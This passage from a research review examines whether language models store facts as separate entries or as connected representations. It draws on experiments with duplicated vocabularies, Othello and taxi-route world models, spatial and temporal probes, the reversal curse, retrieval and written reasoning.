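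A defender of this view can reply that the celebrity data taught the model a better way to store facts, but that it still stores each one separately. The experiment can't settle this because almost none of its facts depend on each other. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses an adapted version of the same dataset, partly because its facts are "atomic", meaning that none follows from another. The one exception in the original data is a person's work city, which depends on their employer. The model did link the city to the employer, as it would if its knowledge were integrated, but work city was also the attribute it had the most trouble giving when asked about a person by name.

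### One text in several vocabularies

While experiments with biographies test whether a model can retrieve a fact when asked a new question, *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) tests whether a model connects two sets of texts that have the same content. The paper defines *compartmentalization* as treating several presentations of the same material as partly or wholly distinct. In the worst case, the model learns the material from scratch for each one.

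Howe and Wingate made copies of a model's vocabulary. A model receives each token as a number, and the base vocabulary had 16,384 tokens. Token 5,210 keeps its number in the first vocabulary, becomes 21,594 in the second (5,210 + 16,384), 37,978 in the third, and so on up to $c$ vocabularies. The researchers encoded an equal share of ordinary web text in each. The copies of a token start out with unrelated lists of numbers inside the model, so the only sign that they represent the same text is that they occur in the same patterns.

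They trained models of six sizes, from 1.1 million weights to about 1 billion, on roughly 131 billion tokens, at least six times the amount usually considered efficient for models of these sizes. Models with more vocabularies learned more slowly. In their worked example, a model with 41.9 million weights and eight vocabularies needed 5.0 times as many steps as the same model with one vocabulary to reach the same prediction error. If nothing were shared between vocabularies, the model would have only an eighth of the text to learn each one from, which suggests a worst case of about eight times as many steps. The smaller increase may reflect some sharing, though steps and data aren't exactly interchangeable.

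The models' final error also rose with the number of vocabularies at every model size, as one would expect if duplicate knowledge takes up room. A control with two vocabularies supports that explanation. The model learned the first vocabulary more slowly when the second held Russian or more English. When the second held random tokens, the model learned the first as well as it would have alone, presumably because noise has little structure to store.

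Two further experiments showed that the duplication is avoidable. In one, Howe and Wingate gave all copies of a token the same starting values but let them diverge during training, and the penalty disappeared. In the other, they trained a model on one vocabulary and copied its token representations to the rest. After further training for 2% of the original number of steps, the model performed as well in every vocabulary as the original had in one. So a shared solution exists and training can preserve it, but ordinary training from unrelated starting values did not reach it.

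For most values of $c$, the obvious remedy of showing models the same passage in two vocabularies side by side did not improve their ordinary predictions, although they learned to translate almost perfectly in every condition. In models with about 1 billion weights and $c=8$, the error stayed 0.35 to 0.44 nats above the single-vocabulary baseline when these translation pairs made up a quarter of the data or less. (An excess of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct next token about a third less probability, as a geometric average.) When the pairs made up half or more, the excess fell to between 0.19 and 0.24. With only two vocabularies, the excess instead grew from 0.15 to 0.24 as the share of pairs rose.

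Weight decay, a standard setting that pulls weights towards zero during training, lowered the threshold from eight vocabularies to six in a smaller model when three-quarters of the data were pairs. Training the model directly to give matching passages similar hidden states closed about 83% of the gap at $c=6$ and $c=8$, about 26% at $c=4$, and none at $c=2$. In a side experiment with 512 passages per comparison instead of 32, however, the method closed about 43% of the gap at $c=2$. Sharing may become worthwhile sooner when there are more duplicates to remove, but Howe and Wingate offer no definitive explanation for the threshold.

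In a more natural case, they also trained models with 35 million weights on the attributes of 15,000 invented people, written as biographies, as questions and answers, or as both. They chose the number of people so that the facts would strain the models' capacity. A model trained on biographies alone completed 83.8% of biographical facts correctly. Adding the questions and answers in a separate vocabulary lowered the figure to 51.5%. When both formats used the same vocabulary, it fell to 18.8%, even though this model answered nearly all the questions correctly.

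This last result is strong evidence for separate entries, because the model could answer questions about almost every fact but usually couldn't use those facts to complete a biography. Howe and Wingate think the two formats competed for capacity and the model favoured the less ambiguous one. But the result is hard to generalise, because Allen-Zhu and Li's mixed training had the opposite effect, with questions about some people helping the model answer questions about others whom it knew only from biographies. Those models had far more spare capacity. If that explains the difference, formats interfere with each other when a model is nearly full but can support each other when it has capacity to spare.

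### How far the vocabulary experiments carry

Real paraphrases always have more in common than the copied vocabularies did. Every wording of the fact about Mara Ellison is likely to contain her name, or at least the film's. Howe and Wingate removed such cues to create a worst case. In their experiment, matching starting numbers alone removed the whole penalty, which suggests that the cues matter a great deal. But they argue that the problem persists in more natural data. The biographies and questions shared words and still competed, and small models trained on English and Chinese Wikipedia with a common vocabulary did only slightly better than models with separate ones.

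Model size is a more serious worry, because compartmentalization could disappear with scale, as Howe and Wingate concede. Five of their six model sizes are below 42 million weights, they ran few experiments on the sixth, at 1 billion, and most results come from a single training run. For larger models, they point to failures documented by others, such as facts that Calderon and colleagues' models had stored but could not recall, and facts that a model can give in only one language. Duplicate storage would explain these failures, but so would other faults, and Howe and Wingate don't claim to have shown the cause. *How do language models learn facts?* defends the use of small models because earlier work found that they store and use facts much as large ones do. That supports studying the mechanism in small models but gives no reason to expect a fivefold slowdown in a commercial one.

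Storing facts separately also need not prevent a model from using them together. Howe and Wingate cannot rebut this, because they measured prediction error and recall, not inference. Their translation results even illustrate the point, since a model given a passage in one vocabulary could reproduce it in another almost perfectly while gaining nothing from the pairing in its ordinary predictions. Similarly, a model could store Mara Ellison's film and her birthplace in two unrelated entries and still retrieve one after the other, as a database does when it joins two tables.

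Separate storage harms learning. If a model uses one link to recall Mara Ellison's birthplace in her biography and another to recall it when answering questions about her, it may still answer with the old birthplace after being fine-tuned on a corrected biography.

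## The case that models build connected representations of a domain

If a model stored the positions of cities on an internal map, correcting one city's position would also correct its distance from every other city, without retraining the model on each question separately. Proponents of connected representations argue that ordinary training builds such structures. They have read these structures out of hidden states, altered them, and found that the model's predictions changed to match.

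### Learning the Othello board from lists of moves

The best-known evidence comes from Othello, a two-player game on an 8×8 board. On each move, a player places a disc so that one or more of the opponent's discs are trapped in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so the state of a square depends on much of the game so far.

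In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small eight-layer model only on lists of Othello moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, such as "A4", and the training data did not include the board or specify that A4 is next to A5. One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on roughly 110,000 championship games. On new games, the first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained model. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues also trained a model on data that left out every game beginning with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

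They then trained probes to predict from the hidden states whether each square was black, white or empty. A non-linear probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained model.

To find out whether the model used this internal board, the researchers changed it. They took a partial game, picked one square, and adjusted the hidden state until the probe classified that square differently. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because those layers would otherwise reintroduce information from the original board. They then compared the model's predictions for the next move with the legal moves on the altered board. If there were, say, nine legal moves, they took the model's top nine predictions and counted false inclusions and omissions. Over 1,000 cases, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when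 they left the hidden states unchanged. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could reach the altered board, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

The impossible boards are the strongest part of this evidence. No training game could have contained them, so the model cannot have learned a separate entry for each. Changing one square had the right effects on the moves the model predicted elsewhere on the board, as integrated knowledge requires.

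One doubt was that a flexible probe might be working out the board for itself, since linear probes had failed on more than 20% of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed most of it by asking a different question of the same model. Instead of "black" or "white", they trained linear probes to read whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%. The edit also became simpler:

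$$x' = x + \alpha\, p_d$$

Here $x$ is the hidden state, $p_d$ is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at a square, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the edit. Adding this one direction at each layer gave 0.10 errors per case when the edit changed a disc's owner and 0.02 when it erased a disc, compared with about 2.7 in both tests without the edit.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without supervision, and very similar features across models.

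Othello models store in their weights a way of updating a board, and they compute the state of the board from the moves in the context. The Othello results therefore show that next-token prediction can produce connected structure, but they don't show that a model stores what it has learned about the world in that form.

### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for stored structure in Meta's Llama-2 language models. They ran the names of 39,585 places, alone, through a model and saved the hidden state at the last token of each name. A linear probe on the largest model, which has 70 billion weights, explained 91% of the variation in latitude and longitude for places the probe had not been trained on. Similar probes explained 84% of the variation in the death years of historical figures and 89% in the release dates of songs, films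 and books, but only 36% in the locations of places within New York City, most of them obscure.

Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that a probe could produce a respectable map even if the model stored only which country each place is in. The probe could learn where each country lies and put every place at its country's centre, so the map would exist only in the probe. To check, they trained probes with one whole country left out and then tested them on places in that country. On a measure where random guessing scores 0.5, the error in the largest model rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes tended to get the missing country's direction right but not its exact position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a real map, since the model could instead have a hierarchy of regions that don't follow national borders. The results for dates were stronger, as leaving out a whole century of historical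 figures raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119.

They also found single neurons that tracked place or date. In the smallest Llama-2 model, they fixed one date neuron at different values while the model completed prompts that named a famous work and ended "was written in 19". This shifted the predicted decade for the song, the book and the film they tried, so the model uses a date signal for at least one kind of answer. They conjecture that the spatial and temporal structure belongs to a fuller model of the world, but say they haven't shown this.

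### A city inferred from distances

If a model has a map and can locate a new place on it, the model should be able to apply everything it has learned about that location to the new place. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested something close to this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance and direction between known cities and "City 50337", a code name for Paris. Every known city was at least 2,000 km away, so no single statement identified Paris, and the researchers added noise to the distances so that the model could not match them to memorised figures. Four other code names stood for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Each of the five disguised cities had about 5,000 training examples, none of which named the city or its country.

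When Treutlein and colleagues asked the fine-tuned models which city a code name stood for, they named the right city 56% of the time on average, without written reasoning. The models also assigned 57% probability to the right local food in multiple-choice questions where the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. Nothing in the fine-tuning data concerned food, so training on the distances had connected the code name to facts the models had already learned.

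Treutlein and colleagues think it unlikely that the model merely memorised the distances and worked out the city when asked. In their tests, GPT-3.5 essentially failed at the task when it had up to 200 of the statements in its context and had to answer immediately. A model that can't combine distances it is reading would probably also fail with distances it has to recall.

The result has limits. All five cities are famous, so a model might guess the name from a rough position, though the models also did well when the wrong options were cities in the same country. Distances to nearby cities had not appeared in training, and the models made larger errors on them. In another task, models trained only on the inputs and outputs of 19 simple arithmetic functions could often define a function such as $x + 14$. But they beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points when they had to apply one function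 to the result of another. Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable.

### Taxi routes and detours

Critics argue that a model can predict well, and even pass a probe, without a consistent representation of its domain. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of Connect-4 to explain why legal moves are weak evidence of such a representation. In this version, players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. With 1,000 rows, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

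They proposed a stricter standard. A model $m$ recovers a world $W$ if, for every state $q$ and every sequence $s$ that leads to it,

$$L^m(s) = L^W(q)$$

where $L^W(q)$ is the set of continuations that are legal from $q$, and $L^m(s)$ is the set to which the model gives more than negligible probability after $s$. Two consequences are easy to test. After two routes that arrive at the same place with the same destination, the model should accept the same continuations, which they call *compression*. After routes that arrive at different places, it should accept different ones, which they call *distinction*.

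The tests covered models trained on turn-by-turn directions between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan. The directions followed shortest routes for some models, nearly shortest routes for others, and random walks for the rest. All the models gave a legal next turn almost every time, and the one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips. But it treated two routes to the same place alike in only 10% of cases, compared with 50% for the random-walk model.

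To see what map the directions implied, Vafa and colleagues collected 6,400 routes from the random-walk model and drew the streets that the routes would require. The resulting map included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Routes from the true map with random errors added at the same rate produced a much more accurate map, so the model's errors were not just occasional random mistakes.

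They also forced detours by sometimes replacing a model's chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest. Replacing 1% of turns reduced the shortest-path model's share of valid routes from 99% to 66%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 6%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 93% of the time when half its turns were replaced, and 51% of the time when three-quarters were.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, reply that the random-walk model has an accurate map but sometimes loses track of the taxi's position. They could read that position from hidden states with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections they tested. A probe given an intersection and a turn identified the next intersection for 89.2% of the legal turns tested.

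They then showed that the model used the map, by "teleporting" the taxi. Each test used two intersections that were one move from the destination but required different turns. They subtracted the direction representing the taxi's actual intersection from the hidden state and added the direction representing the other. The model chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when they used random intersections.

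According to Beckmann and colleagues, the failures arise because thousands of intersections share a small part of the hidden state. When the signal for the true position weakens, the signal for another intersection can become stronger, and the model then makes a turn that is legal only there. This happens mostly late in a long ride when the goal is still far away. Such positions made up 0.1% of those in ordinary rides but 5.4% in a test modelled on the one used to reconstruct the map. In 94 pairs of routes that failed the compression test, the hidden states still gave the correct shared position at the end of both routes. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the signal for the correct position during the ride, the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and success in the hardest detour test rose from 63% to 72%. This fixed only some of the failures, so either the map has faults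 that they missed or something other than position also goes wrong.

Their defence also covers only one of the three kinds of training:

| Training routes | Compression score | Valid routes with 10% forced detours | Intersections read with at least 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 6% | 12.7% |
| Nearly shortest | 0.05 | 4% | 17.1% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% |

The first two columns of figures come from Vafa and colleagues, the last from Beckmann and colleagues. The criticism stands for models trained on sensible routes. Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello, where the model trained on random games passed their tests and the one trained on championship games failed most of them. Varied data seem to matter here, as they did for Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, because the best routes alone give a model little evidence about what happens off them.

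### Planetary orbits and new tasks

A connected picture of a domain should also help a model learn new things about it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with a model trained on simulated orbits in 10 million solar systems. The model predicted a planet's next position almost perfectly ($R^2$ above 0.9999). Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits well by fitting ellipses, but Newton's laws explained the ellipses and applied to other problems too. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the model had only learned to predict orbits, as Kepler had, or had learned something like Newton's laws.

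Under Newton's law, the force between a planet of mass $m_1$ and a sun of mass $m_2$ at a distance $r$ is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

They fine-tuned the model to predict this force for a sample of orbits, then used software to search for a formula that fit its predictions. Across five samples of solar systems, they got five different nonsensical laws. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$, which does not depend on distance or the sun's mass. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the right law every time. The orbit model had evidently learned to predict positions in a way that did not carry over to forces.

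Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that the model failed but blame its design. The original study had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so neighbouring bins began training with unrelated embeddings, much like the copied vocabularies of Howe and Wingate. When Liu and colleagues probed the trained model's tokens, a linear probe recovered only 86% of the variation in position, and a circular orbit appeared as a blurred cloud. With positions this inaccurate, the model can't compute the distance $r$ accurately, let alone $1/r^2$.

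In small experiments on a simpler kind of motion, they found that the error in the internal map followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}$$

where $D$ is the amount of training data and $V$ the number of bins. On this formula, doubling the number of bins takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

Researchers report that a model fitted ellipses to planetary orbits coherently, as Kepler did, after they gave it coordinates as continuous numbers and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. When they also limited the model to the most recent positions, it developed representations of Newtonian force. In Newton's mechanics, a planet's next position over a short interval depends only on its last two. A model that sees many past positions can predict the next one by continuing the curve, while a model that sees only a few needs something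 closer to Newton's law.

Given this reply, the claim that such models can learn a general law still holds, but only when someone chooses a design that suits the law. Nobody chooses a language model's memory to match the structure of chemistry or film history. The result also shows that a model can connect facts without grasping how some of them explain others, which Kvanvig's account of understanding emphasises. A model that fits ellipses relates each point of an orbit to the others but lacks this grasp.

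### Othello as a collection of local rules

Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by jylin04 and colleagues, which concluded that a model trained on Othello uses a "bag of heuristics" rather than a coherent model of the game. These heuristics are local rules, for instance that a move is probably legal if the square is empty and opposing discs surround it. With enough such rules, a model could produce legal moves in almost every position without any general procedure for tracking the board.

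An earlier finding by Nanda and colleagues fits this reading. If the model works out legal moves from its internal board, the full board should be readable at an earlier layer than the moves. From about the middle of the game onwards, the moves were often readable first. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler cues are enough late in a game, when most empty squares are legal moves. But the model still used its internal board at that stage. When they edited that board in 1,000 late positions, the predicted moves changed to match, with an average of 0.11 errors. The model seems to use both local rules and an internal board, and it may use some of the rules to compute the board.

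In a more damaging test of their own, Vafa and colleagues gave every Othello position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned a model on a few examples, and looked at how it labelled other games. If the model organised games by board position, it should give the same label to lists of moves that led to the same position, and often give different labels to lists that led to different positions. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer already trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating the same position alike and 0.62 for separating different positions, no better than a transformer with no such training, which scored 0.71 and 0.84.

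The trained models tended to group positions that shared the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned one to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping in the taxi model, where intersections with the same legal turns had similar representations. That model also had an accurate map, and the grouping even limited the errors that followed when the model had the wrong location, so grouping by legal moves doesn't prove that a model lacks a more detailed representation.

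In the Othello experiments, changing one square of the model's internal board changes its predicted moves as it should, but what the model newly learns about a position doesn't reliably carry over to other games that reach it. A model can therefore use what it already knows in an integrated way even if its further learning is fragmented.

### Regular and arbitrary facts

The successes so far concern domains where a few facts determine many others. Gurnee and Tegmark's 39,585 places have 79,170 coordinates, which determine about 783 million distances between places. A model that learned the distances one by one would need far more capacity than one that learned the coordinates. Othello needs even less information, because one short set of rules determines the board after any list of moves. In such domains, a connected representation lets a model predict text with less capacity.

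Facts about who is whose mother are different. A model could learn the mothers of 39,584 people and still be unable to work out the mother of another person. Names and nationalities might narrow the guess, but the link is arbitrary, so the model has to learn it in training. The same is true of the fact that Mara Ellison directed *The Salt Road*.

Treutlein and colleagues' models seemed to escape the reversal curse. After training only on a function's inputs and outputs, the models could often find the input for a given output. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this worked because the functions were simple and the models already had the general idea of an inverse. A model can reverse a function that adds 14 by subtracting 14, but it can't calculate Tom Cruise's name from that of his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer.

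Most subjects contain both arbitrary facts and facts that follow from others. A city's position is arbitrary, since no principle puts Paris at 49 degrees north, but the distances between cities follow from their positions. A model has to learn the release year of *The Salt Road* as a separate fact, but can then compare it with other films' years to work out which came earlier. Family relations also have rules, such as that a mother's mother is a grandmother. The step from mother to child follows a rule too, but the rule doesn't supply the child's name, which the model has to find in its weights.

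For this reason, the evidence for internal maps and boards doesn't refute the view that models store arbitrary facts as separate entries. A model could place every film accurately in time and still be unable to name a film's director when given its title. Failures with arbitrary facts also don't show that the maps are absent. A claim that a model has connected knowledge of film history would need evidence about both its internal map and its recall of arbitrary facts.

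### From a decoded structure to the source of the answers

Even in a regular domain, a model might compute a city's position whenever it reads the name and still answer "How far is Lisbon from Madrid?" from a memorised sentence. Beckmann and colleagues take two conditions from the philosophical literature on representation. First, relations among the parts of the representation must mirror relations among the things represented. Second, the system must use that match in what it does, which has to be tested by intervening on the model.

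To test the map of the world, an experimenter could shift the hidden state for Lisbon until the probe read a position near Helsinki, then ask the model several questions. If the model's answers come from the map, this one edit should make it place Lisbon farther from Madrid, closer to Stockholm, and north of Paris. Answers about Madrid and Stockholm that don't involve Lisbon should not change. If the model still calls Lisbon the capital of Portugal, that fact is probably stored separately, which would show a limit to the map's influence.

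An equally large edit in a random direction should not have these effects. If it does, the original edit may be disrupting the model. Removing the position should damage the answers that depend on it, and restoring it when the model makes an error should correct them, as happened in part with the taxi model. Also, if an answer is readable several layers before the map is complete, it can't have come from the complete map.

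The Othello and taxi models have passed several of these tests, but almost only for predicting the next move. In Llama-2, setting the date neuron's value changed one kind of answer, the decade of a work. Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances alone and got correct answers about names, countries and food. A shared structure would produce that range of answers, but they had no access to the model's hidden states and so could not check whether it had used a map.

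## The case that facts are connected at the moment of use

A model that cannot answer who directed *The Salt Road* will probably get it right if someone pastes "Mara Ellison directed *The Salt Road*" above the question. On the view that facts are connected at the moment of use, models connect facts in general the same way, by working out how they are related once they are in the context.

### The same facts by two routes

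Testing this view requires giving a model the same information through training and in its prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) did this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either fine-tuned the model on a set of documents and then asked questions without them, or pasted the documents above the question. For the largest sets, they pasted only about an eighth of the documents. Each question had several possible answers, and they counted the one to which the model assigned the highest probability as its choice.

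One set contained Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities. The model had to pick a person's name from four options, given a description that had only followed the name. With the documents in its context, it was right almost every time. After fine-tuning, it was almost always wrong, although guessing would have been right about a quarter of the time. The fine-tuned model tended to pick other people's names that it had been trained to produce as answers. The near-zero score therefore partly reflects this learned preference, as well as any missing link from the description to the name.

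The other sets used made-up words, so that the model couldn't already know the facts:

- 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", which the model had to reverse.
- 69 pairs of statements, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", from which it had to draw a conclusion.
- 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with real-world relations between them but invented names.

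Having the documents in context generally worked better on these sets too, but by a smaller margin. The unfamiliar words may be one reason, because replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense also made the model much worse at using the documents in its context. Context barely helped when the only fact the articles gave about a category was which larger category it belonged to, and the model had to infer the rest. On some questions, including ones that required combining two statements, a smaller model, Flash-8B, did worse with the articles in context than after fine-tuning. The advantage of context therefore depends on how well a model can use it.

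The fine-tuned models also scored above chance on reversed questions about the 110 categories. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts gave the models another way to infer the answers. A model trained on "birds include eagles" might infer that "eagles are a type of bird" because it has also learned that eagles have wings. They tested only these two Gemini models, which are now old.

### Adding the model's inferences to its training data

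They then improved fine-tuning by adding text that contained only what a model could infer from the original documents in context. They prompted the model to rephrase and reverse each sentence, and to work out what each document implied when read alongside the others. For the film example, it might write "*The Salt Road* was directed by Mara Ellison". Fine-tuning on the original documents plus this text raised the celebrity score to about the in-context level, and on the 110 categories it often did better than having the articles in context.

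This could mean that the model had learned connected facts, or just that it had learned more of them. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found evidence for the second explanation using a different remedy, training a model to fill in hidden words. This raised Gemma-3 4B's accuracy on reversed celebrity questions from near zero to 45%, but accuracy fell to 0% when the training never hid the name that the reversed question asks for. A fact and its reverse also had quite different hidden states, and a linear probe could not tell whether a change in hidden state led from a fact to its reverse or to an unrelated fact.

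Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the model had probably stored two entries, though a non-linear link could have escaped their probe. They did not test Lampinen and colleagues' method, but a reversed sentence in the training data also trains the model to predict the name, so that method may simply create a second entry too.

### Learning what a later task will need

*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation, based on experiments with rats, for why the same model would connect facts in its context but not in its weights. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they passed in a maze, but when they were hungry or thirsty later, they went straight to the right place. Psychologists call this *latent learning*, which means learning something that is useless for the current task but useful for a later one.

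According to Lampinen and colleagues, language models mostly fail to do this. Let $x$ be a text, $t$ a task and $f(x,t)$ the right answer. Training on $x$ with task $t$ teaches the model to produce $f(x,t)$. It doesn't generally teach the model to produce $f(x,t')$ for a different task $t'$ once $x$ is gone, even if the model can do $t'$ perfectly well with $x$ in front of it. For the film, their account predicts:

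| Question | Sentence in the context | Sentence only in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Which film did Mara Ellison direct? | Right | Right |
| Who directed *The Salt Road*? | Right | Usually wrong |

They tested the prediction on small models trained from scratch. In one experiment, the models learned 4,096 codebooks, each pairing 40 symbols with their replacements. The training data included every codebook in full, but the encoded messages in it never used certain pairs from some codebooks. The models could recite those pairs and use them when the codebook was in the context. Without the codebook in the context, they almost never encoded messages that needed those pairs.

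In another experiment, the models saw 20,000 facts about invented entities and the reversals of all but 200. They still scored close to zero on the 200 missing reversals, so a model may fail on reversed questions even if it has learned that relations can be reversed.

### Retrieving the original text

If the facts are usable in context, one remedy is to put them back there. Lampinen and colleagues did this by adding earlier training documents to the context, at least one of them relevant to the question. Models trained and tested this way did very well on both the unused code pairs and the missing reversals. Adding only irrelevant documents did not help. For *The Salt Road*, the steps are:

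1. A search for the film's title finds the stored sentence "Mara Ellison directed *The Salt Road*".
2. The system places the sentence in the context, above the question.
3. The model reads the sentence and answers "Mara Ellison".

This avoids the reversal curse because a search can find a sentence by any of its words.

The models also needed training in how to use context. When no training document contained both a fact and its reversal, accuracy on the missing reversals was only about 12%, even with retrieval. The corresponding figure for the codebooks was about 6%. In simulated mazes, retrieval helped agents find objects that had never been their goal, but they were still far worse at this than at finding familiar goals.

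A bigger limitation is that the researchers made sure the retrieved documents always included a relevant one, and they acknowledge that they did not address the problem of finding it. Their results therefore show what a model can do when it is given the right fact. A real system would often have to choose among thousands of documents that mention the same words.

### Written reasoning as self-supplied context

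A model can also recall facts from its weights and write them into its context. Asked where the director of *The Salt Road* was born, it could write "The director is Mara Ellison", then "Mara Ellison was born in Tromsø", and answer from that. But if it can only recall the title from her name, and not the reverse, it can't complete the first sentence.

*Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) describes this problem in models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for correct answers after long written reasoning. Even with this reasoning, the models could not reverse a fact directly, but they scored well above chance by generating candidates and checking them. To find the film's director, such a model could list directors and recall what each one made until it reached Mara Ellison.

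Checking an answer may be easier for models than producing one. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) found that models from four families learned to verify facts before they could generate them. But checking doesn't help if Mara Ellison is never on the list of answers to check. It can also fail after a fact changes, since the same study found that updated models sometimes accepted both the old answer and the new one.

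Written reasoning also improves recall of single facts. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, compared models with their reasoning switched on and off, using two sets of mostly simple factual questions. To see whether the content of the reasoning mattered, they also replaced it with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash was:

| Text before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
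|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| The model's own reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The meaningless text produced 5.6 of the 7.3 points gained on the first set and 9.7 of the 11.2 on the second. Some of this may come from the model working better in reasoning mode. But writing "Let me think." once helped less than repeating it many times, so the extra computation seems to matter too. These results give little support to the idea that a model does better by writing down facts and connecting them.

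In a further experiment, Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the model the remaining facts with reasoning switched off. They measured how often at least one of up to 100 attempts was right, and the facts helped considerably more than filler of similar length. For example, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal until it had the other kings in its context.

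The kings do not imply who came next, so the model didn't deduce the answer from them. They seem to have made a fact already in the weights easier to recall. Questions labelled as needing several steps or reasoning gained no more than the rest, though there were few of them. Most of the measured benefit is probably better recall of one fact. Connecting facts at the moment of use requires such recall, but also requires working out what two facts imply together.

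Calderon and colleagues also found that, in models designed to reason before answering, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts the models had stored but could not recall directly, compared with at most about 20% of those they had not stored. With reasoning, GPT-5 gained 19 percentage points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, which reduced the gap between them from 9 points to 2. This looks better than the results on purely reversed facts, perhaps because the training data contains many facts related to those from Wikipedia, and these can lead a model to the answer.

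Training can make models better at this kind of recall. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) rewarded a model for answering trivia questions correctly. Its score rose by 9.9% on that question set and by between 0.6% and 4.2% on four others.

In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether facts recalled by one model help another model answer questions. They gave a model a question with up to ten retrieved facts, none of which contained the answer, and trained it to write the missing facts from its weights. A second model without this training then answered the question using the expanded list. Average accuracy on three sets of multi-step questions rose from 24.4% to 31.3% with Qwen2.5-7B, and from 26.4% to 33.2% with Qwen3-8B. Some of the added facts may have stated the answer outright, in which case the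 second model only had to copy it.

### Finding the right facts

The main objection is that a model can only work out a connection if something brings the right facts into its context. Let $r$ be the chance that this happens, $u$ the chance of a correct answer when it does, and $g$ the chance when it doesn't:

$$P(\text{correct}) = r\,u + (1-r)\,g$$

Suppose a model finds facts 60% of the time, uses the ones it finds almost perfectly ($u = 0.98$), and otherwise guesses right 10% of the time. It answers about 63% of questions correctly. Perfect use would add only about one point, while finding facts 90% of the time would raise the total to 89%.

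Even with reasoning, the strongest models in Calderon and colleagues' study failed to recall 11–12% of the facts. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports that the forms of request used earlier in a model's training affect how it later retrieves new facts.

Defenders can answer that people also work out most consequences only when asked. Few people have considered whether Lisbon is north of Nairobi, but many could work it out in seconds, and we would normally say they understood the geography all along. Lampinen and colleagues point out that people also forget things they need. I think this comparison with people answers the demand that a model have every consequence ready in advance. It is less convincing for a question like "Who directed *The Salt Road*?", because the answer is part of the fact the model learned and hardly needs working out.

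When a model connects facts only as a question requires, whether it grasps the connection depends partly on who finds the facts. Knowing which facts bear on a question is a large part of understanding a subject, and in the retrieval experiments the researchers selected those facts for the model. There is a better case that a model grasps the connection if it finds the facts in its own weights. Those who equate understanding with an ability to use what one knows could accept this, provided the model succeeds reliably and without hints. Kelp's account is harder to apply, because the model's answer may rest on the facts it has just written, but its weights don't change, so it has to make the connection again in the next conversation.

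The answer must also depend on the reasoning the model wrote. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in the reasoning and found that on EntityQuestions, 71.1% of final answers were correct when all the facts were true, and 32.2% when at least one was false. Question difficulty explains part of the difference, but a smaller gap remained between attempts at the same question. False facts may have misled the model, or it may have gotten both the facts and the answer wrong because it knew little about the topic.

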